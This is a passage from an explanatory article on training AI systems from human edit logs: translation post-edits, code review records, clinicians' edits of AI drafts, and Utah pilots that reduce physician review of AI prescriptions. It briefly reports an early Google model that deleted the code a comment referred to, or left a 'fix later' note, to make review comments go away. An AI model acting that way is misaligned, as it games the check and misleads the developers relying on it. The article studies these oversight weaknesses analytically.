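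Quality estimation models, which predict how much editing a translation will need and often learn from HTER scores, have a related problem. *Are we Estimating or Guesstimating Translation Quality?* (Sun, Guzmán and Specia, 2020) found that such models could do well when they saw only the source sentence or only the translation. Judging accuracy requires both, so the models had apparently learned which sentences tend to attract edits, for example because the source is complicated or the translation reads badly.

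#### Language models as post-editors

By 2025, WMT had moved to a task in which systems use quality ratings to correct translations. The organizers found that making only minimal edits was still difficult, even with these ratings.

Another weakness of general-purpose language models is that they don't know what a particular client wants. The *LangMark* dataset contains marketing texts that linguists corrected for one software company. *LangMark* reports that even the best language models struggled to improve on the company's own translation engine when they received only the source text and the engine's draft. When the prompt also included 20 similar sentences with the linguists' translations, GPT-4o improved the drafts in every language except Portuguese. The models probably knew enough German or Spanish already and learned the company's way of writing from the examples.

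The test can't separate this from learning the linguists' personal habits, because it rewards similarity to their versions. It also favours the company's engine over its competitors, because the linguists made their versions by correcting that engine's drafts. In Italian, the engine's output had an edit rate of about 15% when compared with those versions, against 25% for the best commercial alternative.

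Some developers now avoid human edits almost entirely. *North Small Translate* (2026), which describes a Cohere translation model, calls human post-edits scarce and hard to scale. Its developers had a stronger language model edit the drafts and kept a pair only when an automatic judge scored the new version higher, concentrating on pairs with large differences in quality. This filter should remove many preferred corrections, since replacing one good word with another rarely changes the score much. It would probably also remove a client's special terms, which a general judge has no basis for scoring higher. The edits that remain reflect the judge's preferences instead of a translator's.

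### When a client's preference is part of the job

Clients pay for many preferred corrections, which is a reason not to treat them as noise. O'Brien (2022) points out that organizations may differ on which fixes are essential. De Almeida gives the example of a software command called "Management", which a translator could render in Portuguese as "Gerenciamento" or "Gestão". Both are good translations, but if the program's menu has "Gerenciamento" and the manual has "Gestão", users will look for a command that doesn't exist. Correcting the manual is then necessary, although no rule of Portuguese requires it.

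This objection is right, and it limits what the Finnish figures can show about commercial logs. Those students had no client, glossary or style guide. The *LangMark* linguists had all three, and many of the drafts they corrected were technically accurate but unsuitable for the company's marketing. If a developer discarded every edit that replaced one accurate translation with another, the training data would lose much of what the company wanted the system to learn.

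A client's rule is still right only for that client. If a developer pools the logs of two companies, one of which wants "Gestão" and the other "Gerenciamento", the training data will contain opposite corrections for the same English word. The developer can fix this by including the client's name or glossary in the context *x*, so that the system can learn when each word is right.

To tell house style from one translator's taste, a log needs more than the source, the draft and the final version. It should also record:

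- which client the text was for, and whether the instructions asked for a light or a full edit
- which versions of the glossary and style guide applied on that day
- an identifier for the translator, and another for anyone who reviewed the work
- the text after each stage, so that a developer can see whether a reviewer reversed the translator's change.

With this information, a developer can compare who makes a given change and for whom:

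| Who makes the change | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Most translators, but only for one client | House style |
| One translator, for every client | Personal taste |
| Most translators, for every client | An error in the draft, or a widely shared view of good style |

The Finnish data contain an example of the second pattern. All three systems translated "how" as "miten", and only one of the 33 students changed it to the synonym "kuinka". A developer with only that student's log could not have known how unusual the change was.

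The comparison works only if translators and clients overlap. If one person does all of a company's Portuguese translations, the developer can't tell house style from personal taste using the log alone. For terms listed in the written glossary, the developer can check the edits against it. For everything else, the company could occasionally give the same draft to a second translator and see which changes both make.

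## What code review records teach a model

On most large software projects, programmers can't add code to the shared version until a colleague has read it. This check, called code review, leaves a detailed record. The programmer submits a change (a "pull request" on GitHub), and the reviewer comments on particular lines. The programmer then revises the code or argues back, sometimes over several rounds, and merges the change once the reviewer approves it.

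*Resolving Code Review Comments with Machine Learning* (Frömmgen, Austin and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Google in which a line of code stored a value at a memory address. The reviewer asked the author to check first that the address wasn't empty, since writing to an empty address can crash a program. The author added the check and replied "Done." The record doesn't show whether the address could have been empty, so the edit may have prevented a crash or only satisfied a cautious reviewer.

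In these records, the submitted code takes the place of the draft *y*, although a person usually wrote it, and the revised code is *y′*. The reviewer asks for the edit and the author makes it. Authors need approval to merge, and renaming a variable is often quicker than arguing about it, so an edit doesn't prove that the author agreed with the reviewer.

Researchers train models on these records for several tasks:

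| Task | What the model receives | What it learns to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Predict whether the change will pass | Submitted code | Whether a reviewer commented |
| Write the comment | Submitted code | The reviewer's comment |
| Make the fix | Submitted code and the comment | The revised code |
| Revise before review | Submitted code | The revised code |

### What reviewers comment on

Most review comments aren't about bugs. In 2009, Mika Mäntylä and Casper Lassenius classified the problems that reviewers found in industrial and student code. About three quarters concerned how easy the code was to read and maintain, and had no effect on what the program did. In 2014, Moritz Beller and colleagues found the same three-to-one ratio among more than 1,400 changes made during reviews in two open-source projects. In *Fine-Tuning Multilingual Language Models for Code Review*, Begolli, Aksoy and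 Neider (2025) cite a figure of only 15% for comments that point to a defect.

The share is lower still among suggestions that come with replacement code. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) examines 25,673 such suggestions from human reviewers in 300 open-source projects. A language model labelled only 616 of them (2.4%) as fixing defects. Reviewers may prefer to describe serious faults in words, since a few replacement lines often can't fix them. But a model that learned only from the replacement code would be trained on very few bug fixes.

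Comments about readability can be valuable because people make mistakes when they change code they don't understand. But many of these comments resemble the preferred corrections in translation.

File order also affects what reviewers comment on. Enrico Fregnan and colleagues analyzed about 219,000 pull requests in 2022 and found that files shown earlier received more comments, even after allowing for differences such as the number of lines added. They then planted two defects in code and asked 106 people to review it. Position made no difference for one defect, but the odds of finding the other were 64% lower when its file came last instead of first.

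To teach a model which changes need a comment, Begolli and colleagues used code that had received no comments in the final version of a pull request as examples of code that needed none. If reviewers pay less attention to the last file in a pull request, some of its faulty code will be wrongly labeled as needing no comment.

Comments can also depend on who wrote the code. In a 2022 study of Google's reviews, Emerson Murphy-Hill and colleagues examined "pushback", where a reviewer blocks a change in a way the author experiences as unnecessary conflict. Women had 21% higher odds of facing it than men. The odds were also higher for Black, Hispanic and Asian developers than for white developers, and for older developers than for younger ones. These differences don't show that the reviewers were wrong about any particular change. But if some groups face more objections to similar code, a model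 trained on the comments could learn to object to whatever is typical of those groups' code, even without knowing who wrote it.

### Learning the fix from the record

In *Towards Automating Code Review Activities* (2021), Tufano, Pascarella and colleagues trained two early models on 17,194 cases from open-source Java projects. Each case held a short piece of submitted code, one reviewer comment and the revised code. One model had to produce the revised code from the submitted code alone, and the other also received the comment.

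| Share of cases where the model reproduced the author's revision | One attempt | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted code only | 3% | 16% |
| Submitted code and comment | 12% | 31% |

The reviewer's comment made the model's first attempt four times as likely to succeed, partly because it specified which of many reasonable changes the reviewer wanted. The gain therefore doesn't show that the comments contained facts about bugs. As in the automatic post-editing competitions, the score measured only agreement with one person's edit.

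The following year the same group built a dataset of 167,799 cases for *Using Pre-Trained Models to Boost Code Review Automation* (Tufano, Pascarella and colleagues, 2022) and added the task of writing comments. They kept only pull requests that reviewers eventually accepted, and only comments followed by a change to the code. This sensibly removes remarks like "looks good to me", but it also removes cases where the author persuaded the reviewer that the code was already right, which would teach a model when not to ask for a change. Such cases may be common, since Beller and colleagues found that authors discarded 7% to 35% of review comments.

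### Cleaning the comments

Even after this kind of filtering, a lot of unsuitable material remains. In *Too Noisy To Learn*, Liu, Lin and Thongtanunam (2025) examined a sample of 270 comments from CodeReviewer, a widely used dataset with about 118,000 training examples. They judged 36% to be "noisy", meaning unclear or not requesting a specific change. One example was "Why do we have this flag?"

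Centellas-Claros, Pakarati-Cofre and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training Data for Generating Code Review Comments*, used a broader test on 383 examples from the same dataset. They asked whether a model that saw only the changed lines could be expected to write the comment, and answered no for 184 of them (48%):

| Problem | Examples |
|---|---|
| The comment doesn't ask for a change | 98 |
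| The comment depends on information outside the changed lines | 61 |
| The comment's meaning is unclear | 25 |

The 61 comments that depend on outside information pose the same problem as the planner's promotion, which wasn't in the forecasting system's inputs. A reviewer may know that another file already handles a case, but a model that sees only the changed lines can learn little more than how often reviewers make such remarks. Centellas-Claros and colleagues describe this as learning to guess a review instead of inferring it. Deleting these examples would prevent the guessing, but the model would need to see the other files to learn what the reviewer knew.

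It's less clear that questions should be filtered out. Frömmgen and colleagues treat "does this field ever become null?" as a possible request for a check, because the code's author may investigate and find a bug. A strict filter could discard the question that led to the most important fix in a review.

Liu and colleagues filtered the training set with GPT-3.5, keeping about a third of it. In their hand-labelled sample, this raised the share of valid comments from 64% to 85%, but the filter also removed nearly two thirds of the valid ones. A model trained on the smaller set still wrote better comments. On a sample of 100 code changes, people rated its comments as more informative, with the average rising from 3.44 to 4.27 out of 5. Training on a random third of the original data brought no improvement on an automatic measure of similarity to human comments, so the gain on that measure came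 from the selection.

But Liu and colleagues chose not to judge whether the comments were logically correct, because that often depends on code outside the change. The model trained on the filtered comments wrote clearer and more specific ones, but these can still be wrong. *Balancing Usefulness and Naturalness* (2026) describes another way to curate review comments with a language model, using criteria such as clarity, conciseness and civility, which a comment could meet even if the problem it reports doesn't exist.

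Centellas-Claros and colleagues found that describing the different problems to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini barely improved the filtering. A current model would probably identify vague comments more reliably than these older ones, but it still couldn't check a claim about another file from the changed lines alone.

### Giving experienced reviewers more weight

Instead of deleting comments, a developer can give some reviewers more influence. Lin, Thongtanunam and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Reviewer Experience in Code Review Comment Generation*, multiplied each example's contribution to training by a weight *w* that grows with the reviewer's experience of the project. For a comment *r* on submitted code *y*, training maximizes

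$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\log\pi(r_i\mid y_i)$$

They measured experience by the share of a project's past changes that the reviewer had written or reviewed, across the whole project or within one part of it. In one example, a reviewer who had done 37% of the reviews in the relevant part of the code warned that an empty value would crash the program. Another reviewer, with almost no experience of the code under review, thought a full stop would look better than a semicolon.

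The best weighted versions produced 29% more comments that applied to the code and 56% more suggestions than the same kind of model trained without weights. Comments identifying functional problems rose by 129%, while comments on readability and maintenance rose by only 21%. So the weighting moved the model toward comments on functional problems, which are rare in the records.

The weights still measure experience rather than accuracy. A reviewer who has worked on the same code for years probably knows where it breaks but may also have strong opinions about naming, and training gives more weight to both the knowledge and the opinions. The bail study could compare judges by what their defendants went on to do, but Lin and colleagues had no similar record of which reviewers' warnings turned out to be right.

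### Proposed fixes at Google and Meta

Google and Meta have both built systems that read a reviewer's comment and propose a fix. Google's model was trained on over 3 billion examples of software work, about 60 million of them from code review. The system shows an edit only if its estimated chance of matching what the code's author would have written is above a threshold. Frömmgen and colleagues found that training only on comments to which the code's author replied just "Done." raised the share of comments the model could fix by more than 20%. This filter removes comments that the author disputed but keeps those where the author gave in without arguing.

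Early versions of Google's model sometimes responded to a comment by adding a note to fix the problem later, or by deleting the code it referred to. The model may have learned this from programmers, who do both when short of time. Users marked the notes as unhelpful, and Google added filters to block both kinds of edit. Measuring only whether the comment still applied would have counted many of these edits as successes.

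In the second version, reviewers also saw the proposed edit while typing their comment and could reject it. If they did nothing, the author received the edit with the label "Reviewed".

Meta's system began with pairs of comments and fixes that experts had checked by hand. Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale*, then trained a smaller model to select more such pairs, for a total of 64,000. They tested three models on 206 past comments before putting each into use:

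| Model | Exact match with the human fix | Fixes applied in use |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59% | 10.5% or 13% |
| Meta's model, 2,900 training pairs | 63% | 16% |
| Meta's model, 64,000 training pairs | 68% | 19.7% |

GPT-4o has two figures because Maddila and colleagues give 13% in one place and report an improvement elsewhere that implies 10.5%. The percentages in the last column are shares of the comments that a classifier labeled actionable. On the test, Meta's two models differ by only 10 comments out of 206. The figures from use aren't a clean comparison either, because each model ran in a different period.

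At Google, the second version proposed edits for 49% of reviewers' comments, and code authors applied the proposed edits for 7.5% of comments. Google Research's *AI in software engineering at Google* later reported that over 8% of comments were addressed with AI assistance. Google's figures can't be compared directly with Meta's because Google divides by all eligible human comments.

Some of the four fifths of Meta's fixes that weren't recorded as used may have been correct. The test used clear comments with accurate fixes, while real comments are messier. Code authors also fix simple things themselves without looking at the suggestion, or paste in part of it and change the rest, which Meta's tracking can miss. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones write much better code. The figures show that how often a model matches past edits is a poor guide to how often people will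 use its fixes, and neither number directly measures correctness.

Meta also ran a randomized trial to see whether the suggestions slowed people down. Reviewers spent 6.7% more time on each change because they checked the AI's fixes as well as the author's code. Meta then hid the suggestions from reviewers unless they chose to open them, and a second trial found no significant slowdown. The trials measured time and not whether the extra checking caught bad fixes, so hiding the suggestions may have made reviews faster by removing a useful check.

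### How often people act on AI reviewers' comments

AI systems now write review comments as well as fixes, and estimates of how often people act on the comments vary widely. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, studied 54,713 AI comments on open-source Python projects. People marked 72.9% of the comments from GitHub's Copilot as resolved, 67.2% of those from Cursor and 54.8% of those from OpenAI's Codex. Zhong and colleagues found that projects adopted 16.6% of AI reviewers' code suggestions, compared with 56.5% of human reviewers'.

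Much of the difference probably comes from the definitions. On GitHub, people can mark a comment "resolved" after fixing the problem or after deciding to ignore it. Zhong and colleagues counted a suggestion as adopted only if the author changed the same line to something closer to the suggested code, and the change was still there when the author merged the pull request. This is much better evidence that the suggestion had an effect, but it doesn't show that the code improved.

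The flag also misses comments that people did act on. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions of unresolved comments:

- In 114, the developer had accepted the comment without marking it as resolved.
- In 112, the developer said the code was intentional, often because of a project requirement that the AI couldn't see.
- In 67, the comment was wrong, for example because it warned about a missing step that had never existed.

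The rest included disagreements, postponed work and fixes that were already in the code. A developer who treated every unresolved comment as a bad one would therefore penalize the model for many useful comments. These discussions may not be typical, because fewer than 7% of the unresolved comments received any reply.

The best predictor of whether people acted on a comment was whether it included replacement code they could apply directly. This may be because comments with code tend to be better, but they are also easier to accept. Atlassian uses a model to choose which of its AI reviewer's comments to show, and optimizes the choice for how often the comments get resolved. Such a system could raise its resolution rate by favouring comments that ask for small, convenient changes over those about serious problems that take a day to fix.

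Zhong and colleagues also measured the code before and after each adopted suggestion, and found that the AI suggestions increased its size and complexity more than the human ones did. This isn't necessarily a disadvantage, because 38% of the AI suggestions concerned defects, and fixing a defect often means adding a check.

### When models write and review the code

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 changes written by AI agents in popular GitHub projects and found that 61% had no recorded review. Somebody may have read the code without commenting, so 61% is an upper limit on the share that nobody checked. Agents wrote 72% of the review comments in the sample. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) summarizes research showing that when people do take part, they often direct the agent instead of judging the code independently.

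In Zhong and colleagues' data, an agent was the first to comment on agent-written code in 928 conversations, and in 94% of them it was reviewing its own code. About 31% of the 928 conversations led directly to a related change, compared with 24.5% when agents reviewed people's code and 47.6% when people reviewed each other's.

Having a model review code it wrote gives some protection, since a model can find errors in its own work when asked to look for them. But if it misunderstands what the program is supposed to do, it will probably make the same mistake as author and reviewer, and the record will contain a change that passed review without objections. A developer who uses such cases as examples of good code is training the model on its own judgment, without human correction.

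Using merges as the signal doesn't solve this, because the decision to merge may not depend much on code quality either. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reviews studies of agents' pull requests that people merged without comment. These studies did not find that code quality explained such merges.

### What tests and later faults can show

Code edits are easier to check than translation edits because a computer can run the code. Meta's first set of training examples excluded changes that failed a test or didn't compile. Its deployed system shows a code author a proposed fix only if the fix passes automatic checks or a reviewer has approved it. Some of Google's training examples paired code that wouldn't compile with the edit that repaired it. The compiler confirmed that these edits worked, so the examples didn't depend on a reviewer's opinion.

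But submitted code has usually passed the project's tests before a reviewer reads it, so a bug the reviewer finds is often one the tests missed, and a bad fix can pass the same tests. For example, the loop from the start of this article adds up a list of prices but skips the first one. If the only test uses a list that starts with a price of zero, both the faulty loop and the corrected one pass. To confirm that the edit was right, somebody has to write a test that fails on the old version and passes on the new one.

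Even good tests cover only some of what reviewers do. They can show that a loop skips a price, but not that `total_price` is a better name than `tp`. About three quarters of the problems found in review concern readability and maintenance, so most of the edits in these records can't be checked with tests.

Defects that appear later could help evaluate both kinds of edit, since code that is hard to maintain should eventually cause more of them. Lin and colleagues cite earlier research which found that parts of a program were more likely to have defects if their reviewers had little experience writing or reviewing code. This is evidence that review quality affects outcomes, but it covers whole parts of a program, so it doesn't show which edits helped.

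Linking a single edit to a later fault is hard. A revert, which undoes a merged change, doesn't always indicate a fault, because plans may have changed or two correct changes may have conflicted. A bug report may arrive months later, after several people have edited the same lines. Google and Meta measure success much earlier. Google mainly tracks the share of comments that authors resolve with a proposed edit, while Meta counts applied fixes and tracks review time. Both companies keep the history of their code, so they could check whether the proposed fixes that authors accepted led to more reverts or bug reports than the fixes authors wrote themselves.

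## What it means when an output is left unedited

Many edit logs consist mostly of empty edits. In Fildes and Goodwin's study, the retailer's planners left about 92% of their forecasts unchanged, and in Berger and colleagues' Russian training set, people left 57% of the drafts unchanged. Imitation training treats each unchanged output as a correct answer. Whether that is safe depends mostly on the editors' catch rate, the share of wrong outputs they correct.

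Suppose a system writes 1,000 drafts and 100 of them contain an error. Editors correct 85 of those and also change a quarter of the 900 correct drafts for reasons of taste. For simplicity, assume an editor who misses an error leaves the whole draft unchanged.

| | Draft had an error | Draft was correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited | 85 | 225 | 310 |
| Unedited | 15 | 675 | 690 |

Only 15 of the 690 unedited drafts (2.2%) were wrong, compared with 10% of all drafts, so it is reasonable to treat unedited drafts as approved. It is much less reasonable to treat an edit as a sign of error, because only 85 of the 310 edited drafts (27%) contained an error.

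If the editors catch only 30% of the errors, 70 of the 745 unedited drafts (9.4%) are wrong. That is barely better than the 10% the developer would get by picking drafts at random.

In general, let *e* be the share of drafts with an error, *c* the catch rate and *t* the share of correct drafts that editors change anyway. Then

$$\text{share of unedited drafts that are wrong}=\frac{e(1-c)}{e(1-c)+(1-e)(1-t)}$$

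Unedited drafts are wrong less often than drafts overall only if editors change a larger share of the wrong drafts (*c*) than of the correct ones (*t*). An editor who cares about style and doesn't check facts might catch a fifth of the errors while changing a quarter of the correct drafts. If 10% of all drafts are wrong (*e* = 0.1), 10.6% of the drafts this editor leaves unedited are wrong, so the lack of an edit is very weak evidence that a draft is wrong.

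### Why the log doesn't reveal the catch rate

In the first example, the log shows that editors changed 310 drafts out of 1,000. Very different situations would produce the same number:

| Drafts with an error | Errors corrected | Correct drafts changed | Unedited drafts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 85 (85%) | 225 of 900 | 15 of 690 (2%) |
| 100 | 30 (30%) | 280 of 900 | 70 of 690 (10%) |
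| 283 | 85 (30%) | 225 of 717 | 198 of 690 (29%) |

To tell the first row from the last, somebody has to examine the unedited drafts or plant known errors among them, because that is where the rows differ. An expert who sorted every edit would count 85 necessary and 225 preferred corrections in both rows.

Studies that measured how often people catch errors found fairly high rates. De Almeida's editors missed 18% of the changes their drafts needed. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, cites a drop in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% when people reviewed notes made by speech recognition, a catch rate of about 88%. But people may check more carefully in a study than at the end of a shift.

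An empty edit can also mean that the editor gave up. Koponen and Salmi (2015), in *On the correctness of machine translation*, asked 48 translation students to correct Finnish machine translations without seeing the English. The students could mark a sentence "nothing to correct" or "unintelligible" instead of editing it. They left 408 sentences unedited:

| What the student marked | Sentences |
|---|---|
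| Unintelligible | 331 |
| Nothing to correct | 66 |
| Neither | 11 |

An ordinary log would show 408 empty edits, and more than three quarters of those sentences had the wrong meaning. Even among the 66 that students explicitly approved, 9 had the wrong meaning. The drafts were much worse than current ones, and few people edit translations without seeing the original, as these students did. But a second button for rejecting a draft without fixing it would be useful in any log.

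### Errors in fluent drafts

Editors may miss more errors when a draft reads well. In *The impact of Google Neural Machine Translation on Post-editing by student translators*, Yamada (2019) had 28 students correct a Japanese translation that Google's neural system had produced from a passage about Steve Jobs. Yamada compared the results with a 2014 experiment in which 43 similar students had corrected a translation of the same passage by Google's older statistical system.

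| | Statistical system | Neural system |
|---|---|---|
| Major errors in the draft | 31 | 10 |
| Major errors the average student corrected | 24.1 | 6.8 |
| Major errors the average student missed | 6.9 | 3.2 |
| Catch rate | 78% | 68% |
| Amount of editing (0 = none) | 0.247 | 0.210 |

Yamada attributes the 10-point gap to the neural system making mistakes like a person's, which are harder to notice than garbled grammar. The system may instead have eliminated the easy errors and kept the difficult ones. With only 10 major errors in one passage, the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. The gap itself is also uncertain, since individual students caught anywhere from 40% to 90% of the errors.

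Under either explanation, the log became a less complete record of the better system's errors, because a larger share of them never appeared in the edits. The better system still led to better translations, with about half as many major errors in the final text. An earlier study by Comparin and Mendes, which Yamada cites, found a similar gap between kinds of error. Editors corrected 85% of errors overall, but a relatively high number of the ones they missed concerned accuracy, not fluency.

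For *Beyond Human-Only*, a 2024 study at Google, Liu, Riley and colleagues had linguists correct English–German translations by professional translators and by GPT-4. Expert raters gave GPT-4's drafts the better average score, yet the linguists changed 68% of its segments and only 35% of the human ones. The researchers suggest that editors overlook errors in human translations because the patterns are familiar.

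The raters marked 439 minor fluency errors in GPT-4's drafts and 242 in the human ones, which explains part of the gap. By contrast, Zouhar and colleagues found that reviewers in Czech changed a human translation more than a machine one. So it isn't clear that editors are generally more lenient with human writing.

The evidence is stronger that editors missed many errors in the human translations. Raters found no errors in about 38% of those segments, but editors left 65% unchanged. So raters found errors in at least four in ten of the unchanged segments, though many of these errors were minor. Human editing reduced the number of major errors by only 2.7%, while a language model that corrected the same translations reduced it by 27.8%. Current models write more like people than GPT-4 did, so editors may now miss more errors in machine drafts too.

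### Staying close to the draft

People who start from a draft tend to keep wording they wouldn't have chosen themselves. Researchers call the result "post-editese". In 2019 Antonio Toral found that edited machine translations used simpler language than translations from scratch and followed the source language more closely. Later studies have found the pattern less consistently, so it may depend on the language and the kind of text.

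Liu, Riley and colleagues found that edited translations stayed similar to their original drafts and that some of the drafts' quality carried over. On a scale where lower is better, professional editing improved GPT-4's drafts from 3.30 to 2.98 and those of a middle-ranked system from 6.45 to 3.83. The editors closed most, but not all, of the gap between the two systems, so what counts as a finished translation in the log depends on which system wrote the draft.

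In *Editing with AI* (2025), Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues asked nine eye surgeons in India to answer 144 questions about cataract surgery. For each question, one doctor wrote an answer from scratch, another could edit a GPT-4o draft directly, and a third told the model what to change. The doctors who could edit directly changed only 34 of the 144 drafts.

The average times imply that the doctors spent about 21 seconds on each draft they left alone, which is long enough to read a few sentences, so they weren't simply clicking through. One doctor left a draft that advised patients to wait a week before washing their hair, though he would have told them two weeks, because it was "not completely wrong". Another worried that the drafts were changing how doctors think. If that happens, doctors will stop making edits because they have come to agree with the system, whether or not it is right.

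Starting from a draft also made answers longer. Doctors who wrote from scratch averaged about 90 characters per answer, while answers that began as drafts averaged 335. A model trained on the second group would learn that doctors approve of answers nearly four times as long as the ones they write on their own.

Accepting the drafts doesn't seem to have harmed the answers. Other doctors, who rated the answers without knowing how they had been produced, judged those in the edited group more accurate and complete than those written from scratch. They rated 7 answers in the edited group as harmful, compared with 14 of those written from scratch. For most of these questions, doctors were probably right to leave the draft alone, even when they would have answered differently.

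Clinicians in real clinics edit much more. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that in live pilots of AI-drafted replies, clinicians used few of the drafts and had to edit nearly all of those before sending. Unused drafts are as hard to interpret as unedited ones. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that staff at a New York health system used 19.4% of drafts, but the AI also drafted replies to messages that nobody answered, so many of the unused drafts were not rejected.

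Clinicians' choices carry some information about quality. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) used data from Stanford's health system and found an average of 0.27 errors in the drafts that clinicians used, compared with 0.69 in those they discarded, though some subtle omissions were slightly more common in the drafts they used. These figures are rough because a language model labelled the errors, and its detailed labels matched a physician's exactly on only half of a test set.

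The result for omissions is plausible because an editor can see a wrong sentence but has to think of a missing one. Sharma and colleagues saw the same tendency when doctors edited drafts directly. The doctors made 39 deletions but added new content to only 14 answers.

### When unedited drafts become training data

Developers have good reasons to train on text that began as a machine draft. Liu, Riley and colleagues estimate that correcting a machine translation costs about 60% as much as translating from scratch, and corrected GPT-4 drafts were among the best translations in their study. But when a system trains on its own unedited drafts, its errors become examples of correct work.

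The 1,000 drafts can show how this works. Suppose that 80 of the 100 errors are obvious and 20 are subtle. Editors correct all of the obvious ones and a quarter of the subtle ones, which makes 85. The developer then trains a new version on the final texts, and it reproduces errors at the rate at which they appear there:

| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts with an error | 100 | 15 |
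| Errors that editors correct | 85 | about 4 |
| Errors that editors miss | 15 | about 11 |
| Catch rate | 85% | 25% |

The second version is much better, but the log makes it look better than it is. Corrections have fallen by about 95%, while errors that reach readers have fallen by only a quarter. A developer who assumed that editors still caught 85% of errors would infer from the 4 corrections that editors had missed fewer than one error.

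In this example, retraining preserves the subtle errors without adding to them. Retraining can also make an answer more common than people would have made it on their own. Suppose that half of a hospital's doctors would tell patients to wait one week before washing their hair and half would say two. A model gives a slightly higher probability to one week and, because it always produces its most likely answer, puts one week in every draft. If doctors change a tenth of the drafts, 90% of the final answers recommend one week. The next version trains on those answers, which look like strong medical support for a preference that began in the model.

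Preference learning avoids this loop because an empty edit gives it no signal, but for the same reason it can't correct a subtle error that nobody edits. Training directly on edit cost could make the problem worse, because a mistake that editors miss has the same low edit cost as a correct answer.

### Checking less as edits fall

When people rarely change a system's output, paying them to check all of it starts to look wasteful. Utah is testing reduced human review in medicine, under agreements that temporarily relax state rules for companies using AI. In October 2026 the state began a pilot in which a Nolla Health system can issue new acne prescriptions, with three stages of physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

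ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages of physician review. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient receives it. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions by itself and a physician checks them afterwards in daily reviews. In the third, physicians review a sample each week. Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. That figure would be more informative if the clinicians had chosen a treatment before they saw the system's choice.

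The acne pilot's stages are defined by number of patients. Another Utah agreement, which allows a company called Legion to use AI to renew psychiatric prescriptions such as antidepressants, ties review to how often physicians agree with the AI. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, physicians review the first 250 requests before the pharmacy receives them and must agree with the AI in more than 98%. They review the next 1,000 afterwards and must agree in more than 99%. The company then moves to random monthly samples.

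A careless reviewer makes these targets easier to meet. Suppose that 4% of the AI's decisions are wrong and that physicians accept all of the correct ones:

| Physicians' catch rate | Agreement on the first 250 | Agreement on the next 1,000 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 96.6% | 96.6% | Fails the first stage |
| 30% | 98.8% | 98.8% | Passes the first stage, fails the second |
| 20% | 99.2% | 99.2% | Passes both |

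The stricter second target helps, but whether the same AI moves to lighter review still depends on how carefully people check it. Agreement can also understate a system's quality, since the physician may be wrong. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) cites a study of 500 urgent-care cases. Experts reviewed the cases in which an AI and a clinician had made different diagnoses, and judged the AI's performance superior in 36% of them.

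That agreement covers an earlier pilot, in which Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions for 192 common drugs. The pilot's measures of success include the share of requests approved without modification, which is close to counting empty edits. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter calling on the state to suspend the pilot. They warned that patients who keep renewing a drug without a proper assessment may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. This is an error of omission, and a doctor who checks renewals one at a time could easily approve every one.

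The state refused in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Officials pointed out that a physician was still reviewing every renewal and that the review would become lighter only after the AI had proved safe. They invited the board to examine the pilot's agreement rates and how often cases went to a human.

There is a good case for reducing review in stages. If a physician had to approve every prescription forever, the AI would save little time. Doctronic notes in its proposal that all but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least some areas, and that clinicians often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient. The alternative to the AI therefore isn't always a careful assessment. The acne system can choose only from preapproved treatments, and the pilot excludes oral drugs and severe acne. A physician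 who examines a small random sample properly may also learn more about the system than one who glances at every case.

Utah also collects evidence besides agreement. Doctronic has to report complaints, any harm it learns of, and how many decisions a physician reviewed, so that unreviewed renewals aren't mistaken for approved ones. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the pilot was still in its first phase after about three months, and nobody had reported a serious safety incident. The office said it was too early to draw firm conclusions about performance.

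The difficulty comes later, when the samples are small and errors are rare. In the last phase of Doctronic's plan, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month. Suppose the AI handles 1,000 renewals a month, 10 of them are wrong, and physicians review 50. If they catch 85% of the errors they see, they will find at least one in about a third of months. If they catch 30%, they will find one in about a seventh of months, so at either rate most months would pass without a correction.

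## Training a model to be edited less

A company that can predict which drafts people will edit can use the prediction in two ways. It can decide how to handle a draft without changing it, for example by sending a translation that probably needs work to a more experienced translator. Or it can preempt the edit by changing the draft until people are likely to leave it alone. If the editor would have made a mistake, preempting the edit puts that mistake in the draft.

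Hiding a draft that people would probably reject falls between the two. In *When to Show a Suggestion?*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023) used 168,807 GitHub Copilot code suggestions shown to 535 programmers at Microsoft to train a model to predict whether programmers would accept a suggestion. On past data, the model could have hidden 53% of the suggestions, and programmers had rejected 91% of those.

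The researchers calculate that hiding 53% of the model's suggestions would raise the acceptance rate from 22.5% to 45.6%, though they expect this figure to be too high. It is too high, partly because their formula undercounts the hidden suggestions that programmers would have accepted. Out of every 100 suggestions, programmers accepted 22.5, and about 4.6 of those would be hidden. That leaves 17.9 accepted out of 47, or 38%. The acceptance rate would still rise a lot, but programmers would lose about a fifth of the suggestions they accepted.

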